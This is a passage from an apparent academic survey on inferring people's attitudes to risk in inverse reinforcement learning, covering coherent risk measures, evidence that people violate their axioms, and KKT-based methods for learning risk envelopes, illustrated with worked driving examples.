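Some alternatives to expected utility other than reweighting fail in the same way. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) extends Rabin's argument to several of them. It starts with an expected utility maximiser who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 over a wealth range of $30,000, and who must therefore also refuse a bet that gains $1,000,000 with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000. Models that behave like expected utility for small changes in a lottery give similar results, under further conditions on how caution varies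 between lotteries. In Yaari's dual theory, the family to which CVaR belongs, even a tiny bet changes which outcomes are worst. This creates a kink at certainty, which is why the theory avoids these results.

The escape depends on the person having no other risks. Consider someone who minimises CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$. For the $10 toss alone, the worst half of outcomes is losing, so the risk is 10 and the person refuses. Suppose the same person also faces an even chance of a $1,000 repair bill, unrelated to the toss. The worst half of outcomes is then those with the bill, and the person still wins the toss in half of them. Taking the toss lowers the CVaR from 1,000 to 999.5, so the person accepts. If people refuse small favourable bets even when they carry large risks like this, a model such as CVaR cannot explain the refusals without extreme caution elsewhere. Safra and Segal (2008) concluded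 that arguments like Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general.

Bleichrodt and colleagues reject the assumption behind this extension. They argue that people judge each new bet as a change from a reference point, their present position, rather than combining it with their other risks. IRL makes a similar simplification when it counts only the costs of the task at hand.

But their experiment also counts against reweighting as the reason people refuse small bets. For each participant, they measured the probability $r$ that the participant weights as one half ($r=0.63$ in their illustration). They then offered a gain of €11 with probability $r$ and a loss of €10 otherwise. This bet cancels the effect of reweighting, so participants would accept it if reweighting caused the refusals. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that reweighting contributed nothing to the paradox and that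 its only cause was loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### Shifting the stakes

Loss aversion conflicts with translation invariance. In its simplest form, a person multiplies every loss by some $\lambda>1$, counts gains at face value, and minimises the expected result. This rule is monotone, positively homogeneous and subadditive. With $\lambda=2$, the $10 toss scores $0.5\times20-0.5\times11=4.5$, so the person refuses it. If a certain gift of $10 is added to both options, the choice is between $10 for sure and an even chance of nothing or $21. If the reference point doesn't move, the person now gambles, because neither outcome counts as a loss and the gamble's expected value is $10.50. Under translation invariance, the gift could not have changed the choice.

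The risk attitude inferred from behaviour therefore depends on the reference point. A person looks risk-neutral if every outcome is a loss, because the rule then only multiplies the expected cost by $\lambda$, but the same person looks cautious if some outcomes are gains.

In 2018, Trautmann and Wakker reported violations of a related condition, weak certainty independence. Under this condition, if two options each contain the same fixed outcome in the same proportion, changing that outcome in both does not change which option a person prefers. When utility is linear, this amounts to translation invariance. They also found that people are not always averse to ambiguity. Their model allows for the violations by including a reference point.

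### Raising the stakes

Majumdar and colleagues make the unknown feature weights sum to one. This relies on positive homogeneity, which implies that multiplying all the stakes by the same positive number doesn't change a person's choices.

In 2002, Holt and Laury tested the effect of scale with a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral person would choose the safer lottery four times, but participants chose it 5.2 times on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied the real prizes by 20, 50 and 90, the average rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2. Multiplying hypothetical prizes had little effect.

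Under CVaR, five safe choices imply an $\alpha$ between about 0.72 and 0.91, and seven imply an $\alpha$ between about 0.36 and 0.54. A learner that fitted CVaR to a person's choices about a few dollars would therefore underestimate that person's caution about a few hundred.

Harrison and colleagues objected in 2005 that participants had faced the small stakes before the large ones, so the order could explain part of the increase in caution. Holt and Laury then ran a version without this order effect, and caution still rose with the stakes. The rise is much smaller than exponential disutility implies. A person with that disutility who made five safe choices at the original scale would consider almost only the worst case at 90 times the scale. The evidence thus falls between the predictions of entropic risk and those of coherent measures. The effect of stakes is also a reason to interpret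 driving simulator results with care, since participants cannot be hurt in a crash.

### Gambles that people seek

If a coherent measure depends only on the distribution of the cost, subadditivity excludes risk seeking. Independent copies of a cost $Z$ each have risk $\rho(Z)$, so by subadditivity and positive homogeneity their average has risk at most $\rho(Z)$. As the number of copies grows, the average converges to $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. Hence $\rho(Z)\ge\mathbb{E}[Z]$, and a person who uses such a measure never prefers a gamble to a certain cost equal to its expected value.

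People do prefer such gambles in at least two kinds of situation. In the hypothetical choices that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 92 per cent of participants preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. In another choice, 72 per cent preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, which is the gamble's expected value. When the same choice involved losses, 83 per cent preferred to lose 5 for certain.

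A coherent measure predicts the last result, which concerns a rare and severe cost, the kind that matters most in driving. The lottery ticket shows why people's weights on the whole distribution can't be coherent. People who overweight both rare disasters and rare windfalls give less weight to the middle of the distribution, so their weights first fall and then rise as outcomes get worse, which breaks Acerbi's condition.

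An envelope that excludes the stated probabilities can explain some of these choices. For a person to prefer the gamble over the certain loss of 3,000, every distribution in their envelope would have to put the probability of losing 4,000 below 0.75. But the experimenters stated that it was 0.8, so the learner would have to model the person as disbelieving the odds.

### Risk in movement

Steering a car resembles a motor task more than a choice between lotteries. In 2010, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert studied a motor task in which participants guided a randomly moving virtual ball towards a target and lost points for missing it and for the effort of control. With this task's quadratic costs and kind of noise, a risk-neutral controller corrects a given error the same way however strong the noise is. The participants changed their strategy as the noise increased, in the same direction as a risk-averse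 controller would.

This is good evidence against risk neutrality in continuous control, where people rely on practised skill and are not told the odds. It is not evidence for the coherence axioms, because the risk-averse controller in the study penalises the variance of the cost, which is not a coherent criterion. A coherent model might fit the movements equally well, but the study did not compare the two.

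### The axioms as norms

One possible reply is that the axioms describe how an agent should assess risk, even if people assess it differently. Majumdar and Pavone take this position for robots, proposing their axioms as conditions a measure should satisfy to count as a rational assessment of risk. For example, a robot that violated monotonicity could pick a plan worse than another in every outcome.

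Singh and colleagues also introduce the four axioms as a way to ensure the "rationality" of risk assessments, but they use them to model people. The axioms' appeal as norms doesn't show that people follow them. Savage's axioms for expected utility are appealing in the same way, yet people violate them in Ellsberg's choice problems. Singh and colleagues treat such violations as a reason to look beyond expected utility when modelling human behaviour, so violations of the four axioms would be a reason to look beyond coherent measures too.

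A more practical defence is that a coherent measure may approximate people's choices well within a single task. Most of the violations above are unlikely to appear if the stakes vary little, the reference point stays fixed and the important costs are rare and severe. The test for a given task is how well the model predicts behaviour there, and success does not show that the model will work when the stakes are much larger. A robot acting on someone's behalf could still follow the axioms in its own decisions, but to learn what that person wants, it needs an accurate account of how the person chooses, including any choices that break the axioms.

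## How a risk-neutral model misreads caution as a different cost

If a learner models a person's choices incorrectly, the error can end up in the inferred cost function. Most IRL methods don't model a person's attitude to risk separately. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the inferred reward then includes that attitude. This reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions elsewhere.

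### A crash cost four times too high

Suppose a driver can follow the car in front closely or keep back. Following closely costs 2 for the strain, plus 20 for a crash if the car in front brakes, which happens with probability $p$. The driver judges costs by CVaR at level 0.25. If $p$ is below 0.25, the worst quarter of outcomes contains every crash, and crashes make up a share $p/0.25$ of it. If $p$ is higher, the worst quarter consists entirely of crashes. The driver therefore values following closely at

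$$2+20\,\min\!\Big(\frac{p}{0.25},\,1\Big).$$

At $p=0.1$ this is 10, so the driver will accept a cost of up to 10 to keep back, although following closely has an expected cost of only 4.

Suppose a learner watches the driver choose while the cost of keeping back varies. The driver keeps back when that cost is below 10 and follows closely when it is above 10. The learner knows that $p=0.1$ and that the strain costs 2, but doesn't know the crash cost $K$. A learner that assumes risk neutrality solves $2+0.1K=10$ and gets $K=80$, which fits all the observed choices but is four times the true figure.

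The wrong model also matches the driver's valuation when $p$ changes, as long as $p$ is at most 0.25. Its value for following closely is $2+80p$, which is the driver's own formula in that range because $20/0.25=80$.

| Probability of braking | Expected cost | Driver's value (CVaR) | Risk-neutral model with $K=80$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 22 | 22 |
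| 0.5 | 12 | 22 | 42 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 82 |

When $p$ is above 0.25, the model's cost for following closely no longer matches the driver's. If $p=0.5$ and keeping back costs 30, the driver follows closely because the driver weighs that option at 22. The model assigns it a cost of 42, so it predicts that the driver will keep back. The misreading is harmless as long as braking stays rare, but it leads to wrong predictions when the learner applies the inferred cost to heavier traffic.

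The direction of the error depends on the crash probabilities in the learner's data. A learner that watched the driver only at $p=0.5$ would solve $2+0.5K=22$ and get $K=40$. It would then estimate the cost of following closely at $p=0.1$ as $2+0.1(40)=6$. If keeping back costs 8, a robot acting on this estimate would follow closely where the driver would have kept back. So a learner whose data comes from situations where crashes are likely can underestimate how cautious a person is when crashes are rare.

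The error can grow if the robot is also risk-averse. A robot that plans with the inferred crash cost of 80 and applies CVaR at level 0.25 counts the driver's caution twice. At $p=0.1$, it would accept a cost of up to $2+80\times0.4=34$ to avoid the risk, while the driver would accept up to 10.

The equivalence is not special to crashes. Let $b$ be the lowest cost an option can have. If the probability of anything worse than $b$ is at most $\alpha$, then the minimisation formula for CVaR gives

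$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=b+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Z-b],$$

so a risk-neutral model can reproduce the driver's choices by dividing the extra cost of every mishap by $\alpha$. What matters is the total probability of mishaps. Suppose hard braking (probability 0.1) causes the crash and gentle braking (0.3) causes a jolt that costs 4. Neither the crash cost nor the level has changed, but mishaps now have a total probability of 0.4. The driver's value is 12.4, while a model with costs of 80 and 16 gives 14.8.

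The misreading also requires a feature that occurs only in mishaps. If the bad outcome is a 20-minute delay, and keeping back also takes time, no weight on minutes can make a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 minutes as bad as losing 8 for certain. A learner with a Boltzmann model would have to attribute the driver's choices to error. Crashes are easier to misread because they have their own weight in the cost function, which the learner can raise without affecting anything else.

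### Mistaken beliefs

A third possible explanation for the same behaviour is that the driver is risk-neutral, with a crash cost of 20, but believes that the car in front brakes with probability 0.4. Following closely then has an expected cost of $2+0.4\times20=10$.

If one distribution $q^*$ in the risk envelope gives the highest expected cost for every available option, the driver ranks the options by their expected cost under $q^*$, just as a risk-neutral person who believed $q^*$ would. In the example, only the cost of following closely depends on what the car in front does, and that cost is higher if the car brakes. So $q^*$ is the distribution that gives braking a probability of 0.4.

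Expected cost depends on the product of probability and cost, so a 0.1 chance of a cost of 80 gives the same expected cost as a 0.4 chance of a cost of 20. A crash cost of 40 with CVaR at level 0.5 also fits, because CVaR at that level doubles the probability from 0.1 to 0.2. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the corresponding problem in economics, where choices alone do not identify rewards, discounting and beliefs together. Economists can recover beliefs if they know the reward, as with tennis players choosing where to serve, or recover rewards if they assume that beliefs are correct.

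To tell the explanations apart, the learner needs situations in which they predict different choices. The table shows how each of the three drivers would value an option. In the last row, the driver can also pull out to overtake, which has a cost of 2 if the car in front brakes, but 12 if it keeps its speed and leaves the driver stuck in the wrong lane.

| Situation | Crash costs 80, risk-neutral | Crash costs 20, CVaR at 0.25 | Crash costs 20, believes braking has probability 0.4 |
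|---|---|---|---|
| Following closely, $p=0.1$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The driver learns that $p=0.1$ | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| A fine of 20 replaces the crash | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| The driver learns that $p$ is now 0.5 | 42 | 22 | 12 |
| The driver sees that a crash is certain | 82 | 22 | 22 |
| Overtaking, $p=0.1$ | 11 | 12 | 8 |

Replacing the crash with a loss of known size reveals whether the driver has the wrong crash cost. Telling the driver the odds reveals a wrong belief, provided that the driver trusts the figure. Overtaking separates belief from risk attitude because it goes badly when the car keeps its speed. The CVaR driver considers a different worst case for each option and still prefers following closely, at a cost of 10 against 12 for overtaking. The mistaken driver applies a single belief to both options, so overtaking looks better, at a cost of 8 against 10 for following closely.

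An ambiguity-averse driver, who considers every braking probability from 0 to 0.4, behaves like the CVaR driver when overtaking is available, but responds to learning the odds as the mistaken driver does. A learner can therefore distinguish aversion to ambiguity from aversion to known risk by observing the same person before and after they learn the odds.

When each action has only one possible outcome, a person's choices depend on their costs and not on their beliefs or risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli proved this for people with a curved utility function, and for coherent risk measures it follows from the axioms, since the risk of a certain cost is the cost itself. This suggests fitting the cost first in predictable situations, then the risk attitude in situations where the person knows the odds, and beliefs last. But nobody demonstrates choices between certain crashes, so the costs that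 matter most for caution are the hardest to learn this way.

### Which wrong models still recover the right cost

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the general question of when a learner with the wrong model of the demonstrator still infers the right cost. Let $f$ be the learner's model, which maps each cost function to a policy, and let $g$ be the demonstrator's actual mapping. If the true cost is $C$, the learner observes the policy $g(C)$ and infers some $\hat C$ with $f(\hat C)=g(C)$. The learner's model is robust to this error if $\hat C$ is always equivalent to $C$. Equivalence can mean that both have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that both give the same ordering of all policies by expected cost.

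Their theorems give exact conditions for the standard models:

| Learner's model | Recovers the right optimal policies | Recovers the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only if the model is correct and the learner sees every optimal action | Almost never, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | If and only if the demonstrator's most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones | If and only if the demonstrator is also Boltzmann, with any $\beta$ |
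| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If and only if the demonstrator differs only in the strength of the randomising |

The Boltzmann model has the least strict condition for recovering the optimal policies. A demonstrator can make errors of any size and pattern, as long as the best action remains the most likely one. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, but a cautious person often prefers a different one. If keeping back costs 6 and $p=0.1$, following closely has the lower expected cost, 4, yet the CVaR driver usually keeps back. A Boltzmann learner will conclude that a crash costs more than 40. The condition must also hold for every cost function under consideration, so meeting it in a few situations where caution makes no difference is not enough.

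Skalse and Abate do not analyse risk-sensitive demonstrators. They note that none of the standard models covers risk aversion, which they describe as giving losses more weight than gains, and they leave models such as prospect theory to future work. Their measure of success also suits a cautious person poorly. By their standard, a crash cost of 80 is an error even at $p=0.1$, because it ranks policies differently from the true expected cost. Yet a risk-neutral robot using that figure would do what the driver wants as long as braking stays rare. With the correct figure of 20, the same robot would follow closely when the driver would rather accept a cost of 6 to keep back. A robot that ignores its user's risk attitude can therefore serve them better with a wrong cost that compensates for the omission than with the correct one.

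Their theory also shows that two cost functions rank all policies identically by expected cost in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of multiplying by a positive number, adding a term built from a function of the state (as with $J$ in the result of Cao and colleagues), and moving cost between an action's possible next states without changing its expected cost. With $p=0.1$, for example, following closely might cost 2 plus 20 for a crash, or 4 whatever happens. A risk-neutral driver treats these as the same, but the CVaR driver values them at 10 and 4. A risk-sensitive demonstrator's choices therefore carry information about which outcomes are costly that a risk-neutral model cannot use.

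### Small errors about the world

In this framework, a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs plans with different transition probabilities from the true ones, $T$, that the learner assumes it uses. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models is robust to any error in these probabilities or in the discount factor. At the time, they expected a small error to do little damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), however, they concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They measure these errors on a scale from 0 to 1, which tracks how much a robot could lose by optimising the wrong function. It is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, however close the assumed probabilities are to the ones the demonstrator uses.

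An action's expected cost can be zero even when its possible outcomes have very different costs. Suppose an action costs 9,000 if the car in front brakes and saves 1,000 if it doesn't. At $p=0.1$, where $p$ is the probability of braking, the expected cost is zero. At $p=0.11$ it is 100. Scaling up both figures can make this increase as large as one likes, even for an arbitrarily small change in $p$.

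This is a worst case over all possible cost functions, and the error is much smaller for a learner with a few sensible features. If the only unknown is the crash cost, and a risk-neutral driver believes that $p$ is 0.11 when it is 0.1, the learner infers a crash cost of 22 instead of 20. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the set of possible functions is restricted. The theorem is more of a concern for flexible cost functions, such as large neural networks, than for models with a handful of weights.

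An obvious remedy is a better model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that the errors shrink as the models improve. But they also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that infers the reward and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data, preferring joint simplicity. In the driving example, such a learner would favour the misreading, because a risk-neutral model with a crash cost of 80 has one number to fit and the true model has two. Restricting the demonstrator to coherent risk measures rules out some models but neither of these, since both use coherent risk measures.

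### Keeping every cost that fits

Some researchers describe the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, called the feasible set. Others pick one member by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, defines a canonical least-squares reward. Either way, the set depends on the model of the demonstrator. If the model is risk-neutral and the demonstrator is not, the true cost may lie outside the set.

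*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows for imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the learner specifies an upper bound $\epsilon$ on how far the expected return of that person's policy falls below the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound. Each bound is a linear constraint, and the set of remaining reward functions can only shrink as data arrive. Kim and colleagues proved that this set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if no such demonstrator is available.

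The method could accommodate a cautious driver only by treating caution as a mistake. Suppose the driver accepts a cost of 9 to keep back at $p=0.1$. A learner that assumes the driver is optimal requires $2+0.1K\ge9$, so it keeps only crash costs of at least 70 and discards the true one. If it allows the driver to be suboptimal by up to $\epsilon=5$ (in the example's units), it keeps every crash cost of at least 20, which just includes the true one. But confirming that 5 is enough requires knowing the crash cost. Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the rewards to be recovered.

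Observing the same person in several environments is more informative. At $p=0.1$ the driver's choices imply a risk-neutral crash cost of 80, and at $p=0.5$ they imply 40. No single cost fits both, so the feasible set is empty, which shows that the learner's model is wrong. Loose bounds on suboptimality would hide this conflict. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies the case where an experimenter chooses the environments. It shows that a simple greedy procedure extracts close to the most information possible about the reward from a limited number of them. To detect caution in the driving example, the experimenter would need to vary the probability of braking and include at least one value above the tail level, which is unknown in advance.

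Some costs cannot be identified this way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result for variables that the demonstrator's actions do not affect. The braking of the car in front is one such variable. A cost that depends only on what that car does adds the same expected amount to every option, so a risk-neutral follower's choices cannot reveal it.

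Lazzati and Metelli apply the idea of a feasible set to the risk attitude. In their model, a person maximises the expected utility of the total reward, and the learner knows the reward and looks for the utility function. They proved that two utility functions can both fit behaviour in one environment yet share no optimal policy once either the transition probabilities or the reward changes. If the learner could see all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible combination of transition probabilities and reward, only one utility function would fit. No real data set contains that much, but the result shows that observing behaviour in varied situations can in principle remove the ambiguity.

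Lazzati and Metelli's model uses curved utility instead of a coherent measure, and a small test on 15 members of their laboratory gives this choice some support. In a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards, ten of the 15 said they would act differently in the same situation depending on how much they had already collected. A coherent measure reapplied at each step to the remaining costs cannot produce this pattern, because past winnings add the same constant to every option. Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility function together.

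## Inferring the risk measure from single decisions when the cost is known

If the learner already knows the demonstrator's costs, only the risk envelope is left to infer. Majumdar and colleagues developed a method for this case that solves one small linear program for each observed choice. The demonstrator makes a single decision, and then one disturbance occurs and settles the cost. (Demonstrators who plan through several disturbances need a different method.)

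When a driver accepts or refuses an uncertain cost in place of a certain one, the learner gets a single inequality. But a driver deciding how hard to brake chooses from a continuum. Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, points out that such a choice amounts to infinitely many pairwise comparisons, one with each alternative action. Majumdar and colleagues avoid listing these comparisons by using the conditions that any optimal choice must satisfy.

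### Conditions on an optimal choice

Let $g(x,u)$ be the list of costs that action $u$ would incur in state $x$, with one entry for each of the $L$ possible disturbances. Under a distribution $q$, the expected cost is $g(x,u)^\top q$. The demonstrator chooses the action whose worst expected cost over the envelope is lowest:

$$\min_{u}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ g(x,u)^\top q.$$

For any fixed action, the worst case occurs at a corner of the envelope. If the corners are $v_1,\dots,v_N$, the problem becomes

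$$\min_{u,\tau}\ \tau\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau\ge g(x,u)^\top v_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\tau$ stands for the worst expected cost. The learner sees the state $x^*$ and the chosen action $u^*$, but doesn't know where the corners are or how many there are.

A smooth function is flat at its minimum. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this rule to constrained problems, where the objective may still slope downwards at the best point if a constraint prevents moving further in that direction. Each constraint has a non-negative multiplier, which measures how strongly it limits further improvement and is zero unless the constraint holds with equality. At the optimum, the slope of the objective and the constraint slopes, each weighted by its multiplier, sum to zero.

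In the demonstrator's problem, each corner $v_i$ of the envelope has a multiplier $\lambda_i$. The KKT condition for $\tau$ makes the multipliers sum to one, so they act as weights, and only the corners that attain the worst case can have a positive weight. The weighted average $\bar v=\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$ is therefore a distribution in the envelope, and the chosen action's expected cost under it equals the worst-case value $\tau^*$. By the KKT condition for $u$, no small permitted change in the action lowers the expected cost under $\bar v$.

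If the costs are convex in the action, a risk-neutral person who believed the distribution $\bar v$ could have made the same choice. The learner can compute which distributions allow this from the known costs and their slopes at $u^*$.

### The linear program and the cut

Several distributions may make $u^*$ look optimal, and the learner can't tell which of them is $\bar v$. It therefore looks for the one that gives the highest expected cost:

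$$\tau'=\max_{v}\ g(x^*,u^*)^\top v$$

subject to $v$ being a probability distribution and, for each component $u_k$ of the action,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_k}\,g(x^*,u^*)^\top v\ \begin{cases}=0 & \text{if } u_k^* \text{ lies strictly between its limits,}\\ \le 0 & \text{if } u_k^* \text{ is at its upper limit,}\\ \ge 0 & \text{if } u_k^* \text{ is at its lower limit.}\end{cases}$$

The costs and slopes at the observed action are known numbers, so the objective and constraints are linear in $v$. Standard software solves linear programs like this quickly.

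The true $\bar v$ satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least the expected cost under $\bar v$, which is $\tau^*$. And $\tau^*$ is the worst expected cost over the envelope, so no distribution in the envelope can exceed it. Hence every $q$ in $\mathcal{P}$ satisfies

$$g(x^*,u^*)^\top q\ \le\ \tau'.$$

This inequality describes a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The learner starts with the probability simplex, the set of all distributions over the $L$ disturbances (a triangle when $L=3$). After each demonstration, it solves the program and removes the part of the simplex outside the half-space. The remaining set always contains the true envelope, so it is called an outer approximation. The learner can predict the demonstrator's next action by solving the demonstrator's problem with the outer approximation in place of the envelope.

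### A driver who brakes in advance

Suppose a driver has to decide how hard to brake before knowing what the car in front will do. On a scale from 0 to 1, braking by $u$ costs $u^2$ if the car in front keeps its speed and $(u-1)^2$ if it brakes. If the car brakes with probability $q$, the expected cost is

$$(1-q)u^2+q(u-1)^2=u^2-2qu+q,$$

which is lowest at $u=q$. The driver considers every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.4. For any $u$ below 0.5, the outcome in which the car brakes is the more expensive one, so the worst case is $q=0.4$ and the driver chooses $u=0.4$.

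The learner sees this choice, which looks optimal only at $q=0.4$, so $\tau'=0.4^2-2(0.4)(0.4)+0.4=0.24$. The action costs 0.16 if the car keeps its speed and 0.36 if it brakes, so the cut is $0.16+0.2q\le0.24$, or $q\le0.4$. This is the correct upper end of the envelope. But the cut does not constrain the lower end, and a driver who considered only $q=0.4$ would have made the same choice.

Now suppose there is a traffic light ahead. If the car in front keeps its speed, the driver gets stuck at the light, which adds 1 to the cost however hard the driver brakes. For any $u$ above 0, the cost is now higher if the car keeps its speed, so the worst case is $q=0.1$ and the driver chooses $u=0.1$. The cost of this action is 1.01 if the car keeps its speed and 0.81 if it brakes, and $\tau'=0.99$. The cut is $1.01-0.2q\le0.99$, or $q\ge0.1$. Together, the two choices determine the envelope exactly.

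The change from 0.4 to 0.1 also rules out a risk-neutral driver who mistakenly believes that $q=0.4$, because that driver would choose 0.4 in both situations.

Other choices are much less informative. A driver who considers every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.6 would choose $u=0.5$ without the traffic light, because this action costs 0.25 whatever the car in front does. Any smaller $u$ has a higher expected cost at $q=0.6$, and any larger $u$ does at $q=0.1$. The cut is then $0.25\le0.25$, which removes nothing.

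| Situation | Braking probabilities considered | Choice | Cost if the car keeps its speed | Cost if it brakes | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic light | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | At most 0.4 |
| Traffic light | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.81 | At least 0.1 |
| No traffic light | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |

Every driver whose envelope contains 0.5 chooses $u=0.5$ without the traffic light. This includes a risk-neutral driver who is sure that the odds are even and a driver who considers every probability from 0 to 1. The choice shows that 0.5 is in the envelope, since $\bar v$ always is, but the algorithm only records which distributions are outside it.

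Physical limits can also hide a driver's attitude to risk. If the driver with the envelope from 0.1 to 0.4 could brake by at most 0.3, the driver would choose 0.3. That choice is consistent with any $q$ of at least 0.3, so $\tau'$ rises to 0.49 and the cut removes nothing.

### Loose cuts and how they tighten

With two outcomes and one control, the slope condition leaves a single candidate for $\bar v$ unless the control is at a limit, but with more outcomes it can leave many. Suppose the car in front can keep its speed, brake gently or brake hard, and that the driver's cost of braking by $u$ (now on a scale from 0 to 2) is $u^2$, $(u-1)^2$ or $(u-2)^2$ respectively. A risk-neutral driver who believes that the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 chooses $u=0.5$. From this choice, the learner can infer only that the probability of gentle braking plus twice the probability of hard braking equals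 0.5. The highest expected cost under any distribution that satisfies this is 0.75, which occurs when hard braking has probability 0.25 and gentle braking has probability 0. The cut therefore limits the probability of hard braking to 0.25, although the driver believes it is 0.1.

Earlier cuts can tighten later ones. Since $\bar v$ lies inside the envelope, it also lies inside the current outer approximation, so the learner can search that approximation instead of the whole simplex. If previous choices have shown that the driver gives gentle braking a probability of at least 0.2, the bound falls from 0.75 to 0.55, and the new cut limits hard braking to a probability of at most 0.15.

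### What the learner recovers in the limit

The convergence proof by Singh and colleagues assumes that:

- the costs are strictly convex in the action and vary continuously with the state;
- for each disturbance, the actions that cost no more than any given amount form a bounded set;
- the learner sees infinitely many exactly optimal choices, in states that come arbitrarily close to every state in some closed, bounded and convex region.

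Under these conditions, the limit of the outer approximations predicts the demonstrator's action correctly in every state in the region.

The proof uses the tightened version of the program. After each cut, the distribution that solved the program remains in the outer approximation and is now the worst case there for the observed action. Because the costs are convex, the observed action also has the lowest expected cost under that distribution. Every other action therefore has at least as high a worst case, so the updated approximation predicts the observed choice exactly. Strict convexity makes the optimal action unique, so small changes in the state or the approximation change the action only slightly. Since the demonstrated states come arbitrarily close to every state in the region, the prediction at each of those states is also correct in the limit.

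Strict convexity is a demanding condition for driving. For example, a cost that is high whenever two cars touch and low otherwise is not convex in how hard the driver brakes. For smooth costs that are not convex, the KKT conditions still hold at an optimal choice, so the cuts never remove any of the true envelope. Singh and colleagues leave open whether the predictions converge in that case.

The theorem guarantees that the learner predicts the right actions, but not that it recovers the right envelope. If the learner only watches the driver where there is no traffic light, the cuts leave every $q$ from 0 to 0.4, and the prediction of $u=0.4$ is correct. At a traffic light, however, the same approximation predicts that the driver won't brake, while the driver brakes by 0.1. Someone who wants to apply the inferred risk attitude to a task with different costs needs the right envelope.

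Singh and colleagues illustrated the method on a simulated system with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances. For each disturbance, a different randomly generated rule determined the next state from the current state and the controls. The cost was quadratic in the controls and the next state, and the true envelope was the smallest convex set containing some random points in the triangle. After about 20 demonstrations, the outer approximation was close to the true envelope. The learner's error in predicting the actions in 30 further demonstrations had fallen sharply after ten training demonstrations.

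The dimensions of this test favour the method. When no control is at a limit, five controls give five slope conditions, while a distribution over three outcomes has only two free parameters. A typical choice therefore fully determines $\bar v$, and the boundary of the cut touches the true envelope. A system with few controls and many disturbances would produce looser cuts, like the one for hard braking. The simulated demonstrator was also exactly optimal and the learner knew its cost function, so the test measures how fast the method works when its assumptions hold.

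### Where the choices leave the envelope open

The outer approximation includes every distribution that no cut has excluded. Before the first demonstration, it is the whole simplex, so the learner predicts that the demonstrator will plan for the worst possible outcome. The learner therefore overestimates the demonstrator's caution when it has seen few demonstrations.

Li starts instead from a reference risk function, such as a particular CVaR, and finds the function that makes all the observed choices optimal while keeping its largest difference from the reference as small as possible. Where the choices provide no evidence, the answer stays near the reference. Li requires the function to be monotone and convex, and can add translation invariance or the condition that only the probability distribution of the cost matters. Positive homogeneity is optional, so the method can represent a person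 whose caution grows with the stakes. The method doesn't assume a formula for the risk function, and in many cases it is computationally tractable whenever the original decision problem is. A drawback is that the result depends on the reference, which matters most when there are few demonstrations.

Another way to fill the gaps is to fix the shape of the set of distributions and infer only its size. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) do this for a power grid operator in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They assume that the operator considers every distribution within some distance of the historical data, and they use the KKT conditions to recover that distance from one observed schedule. The observer must have the same data as the operator and know every other constant in the problem. The operator's limit on risk must also be binding,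 because if the schedule would have satisfied a stricter limit, the observer can't tell how strict the actual one was. As with the driver who chooses 0.5, a choice is informative about caution only if slightly more or less caution would have changed it.

### Mistakes and changes of attitude

The proof that a cut is safe assumes that the observed action is exactly optimal. Suppose the driver who considers every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.4 means to brake by 0.4 but brakes by 0.3. The resulting cut, $q\le0.3$, removes part of the true envelope. If the driver brakes correctly the next time, the new cut, $q\le0.4$, doesn't restore that part. The tightened version of the program then has no solution, because the first cut removed the only distribution that explains the second choice.

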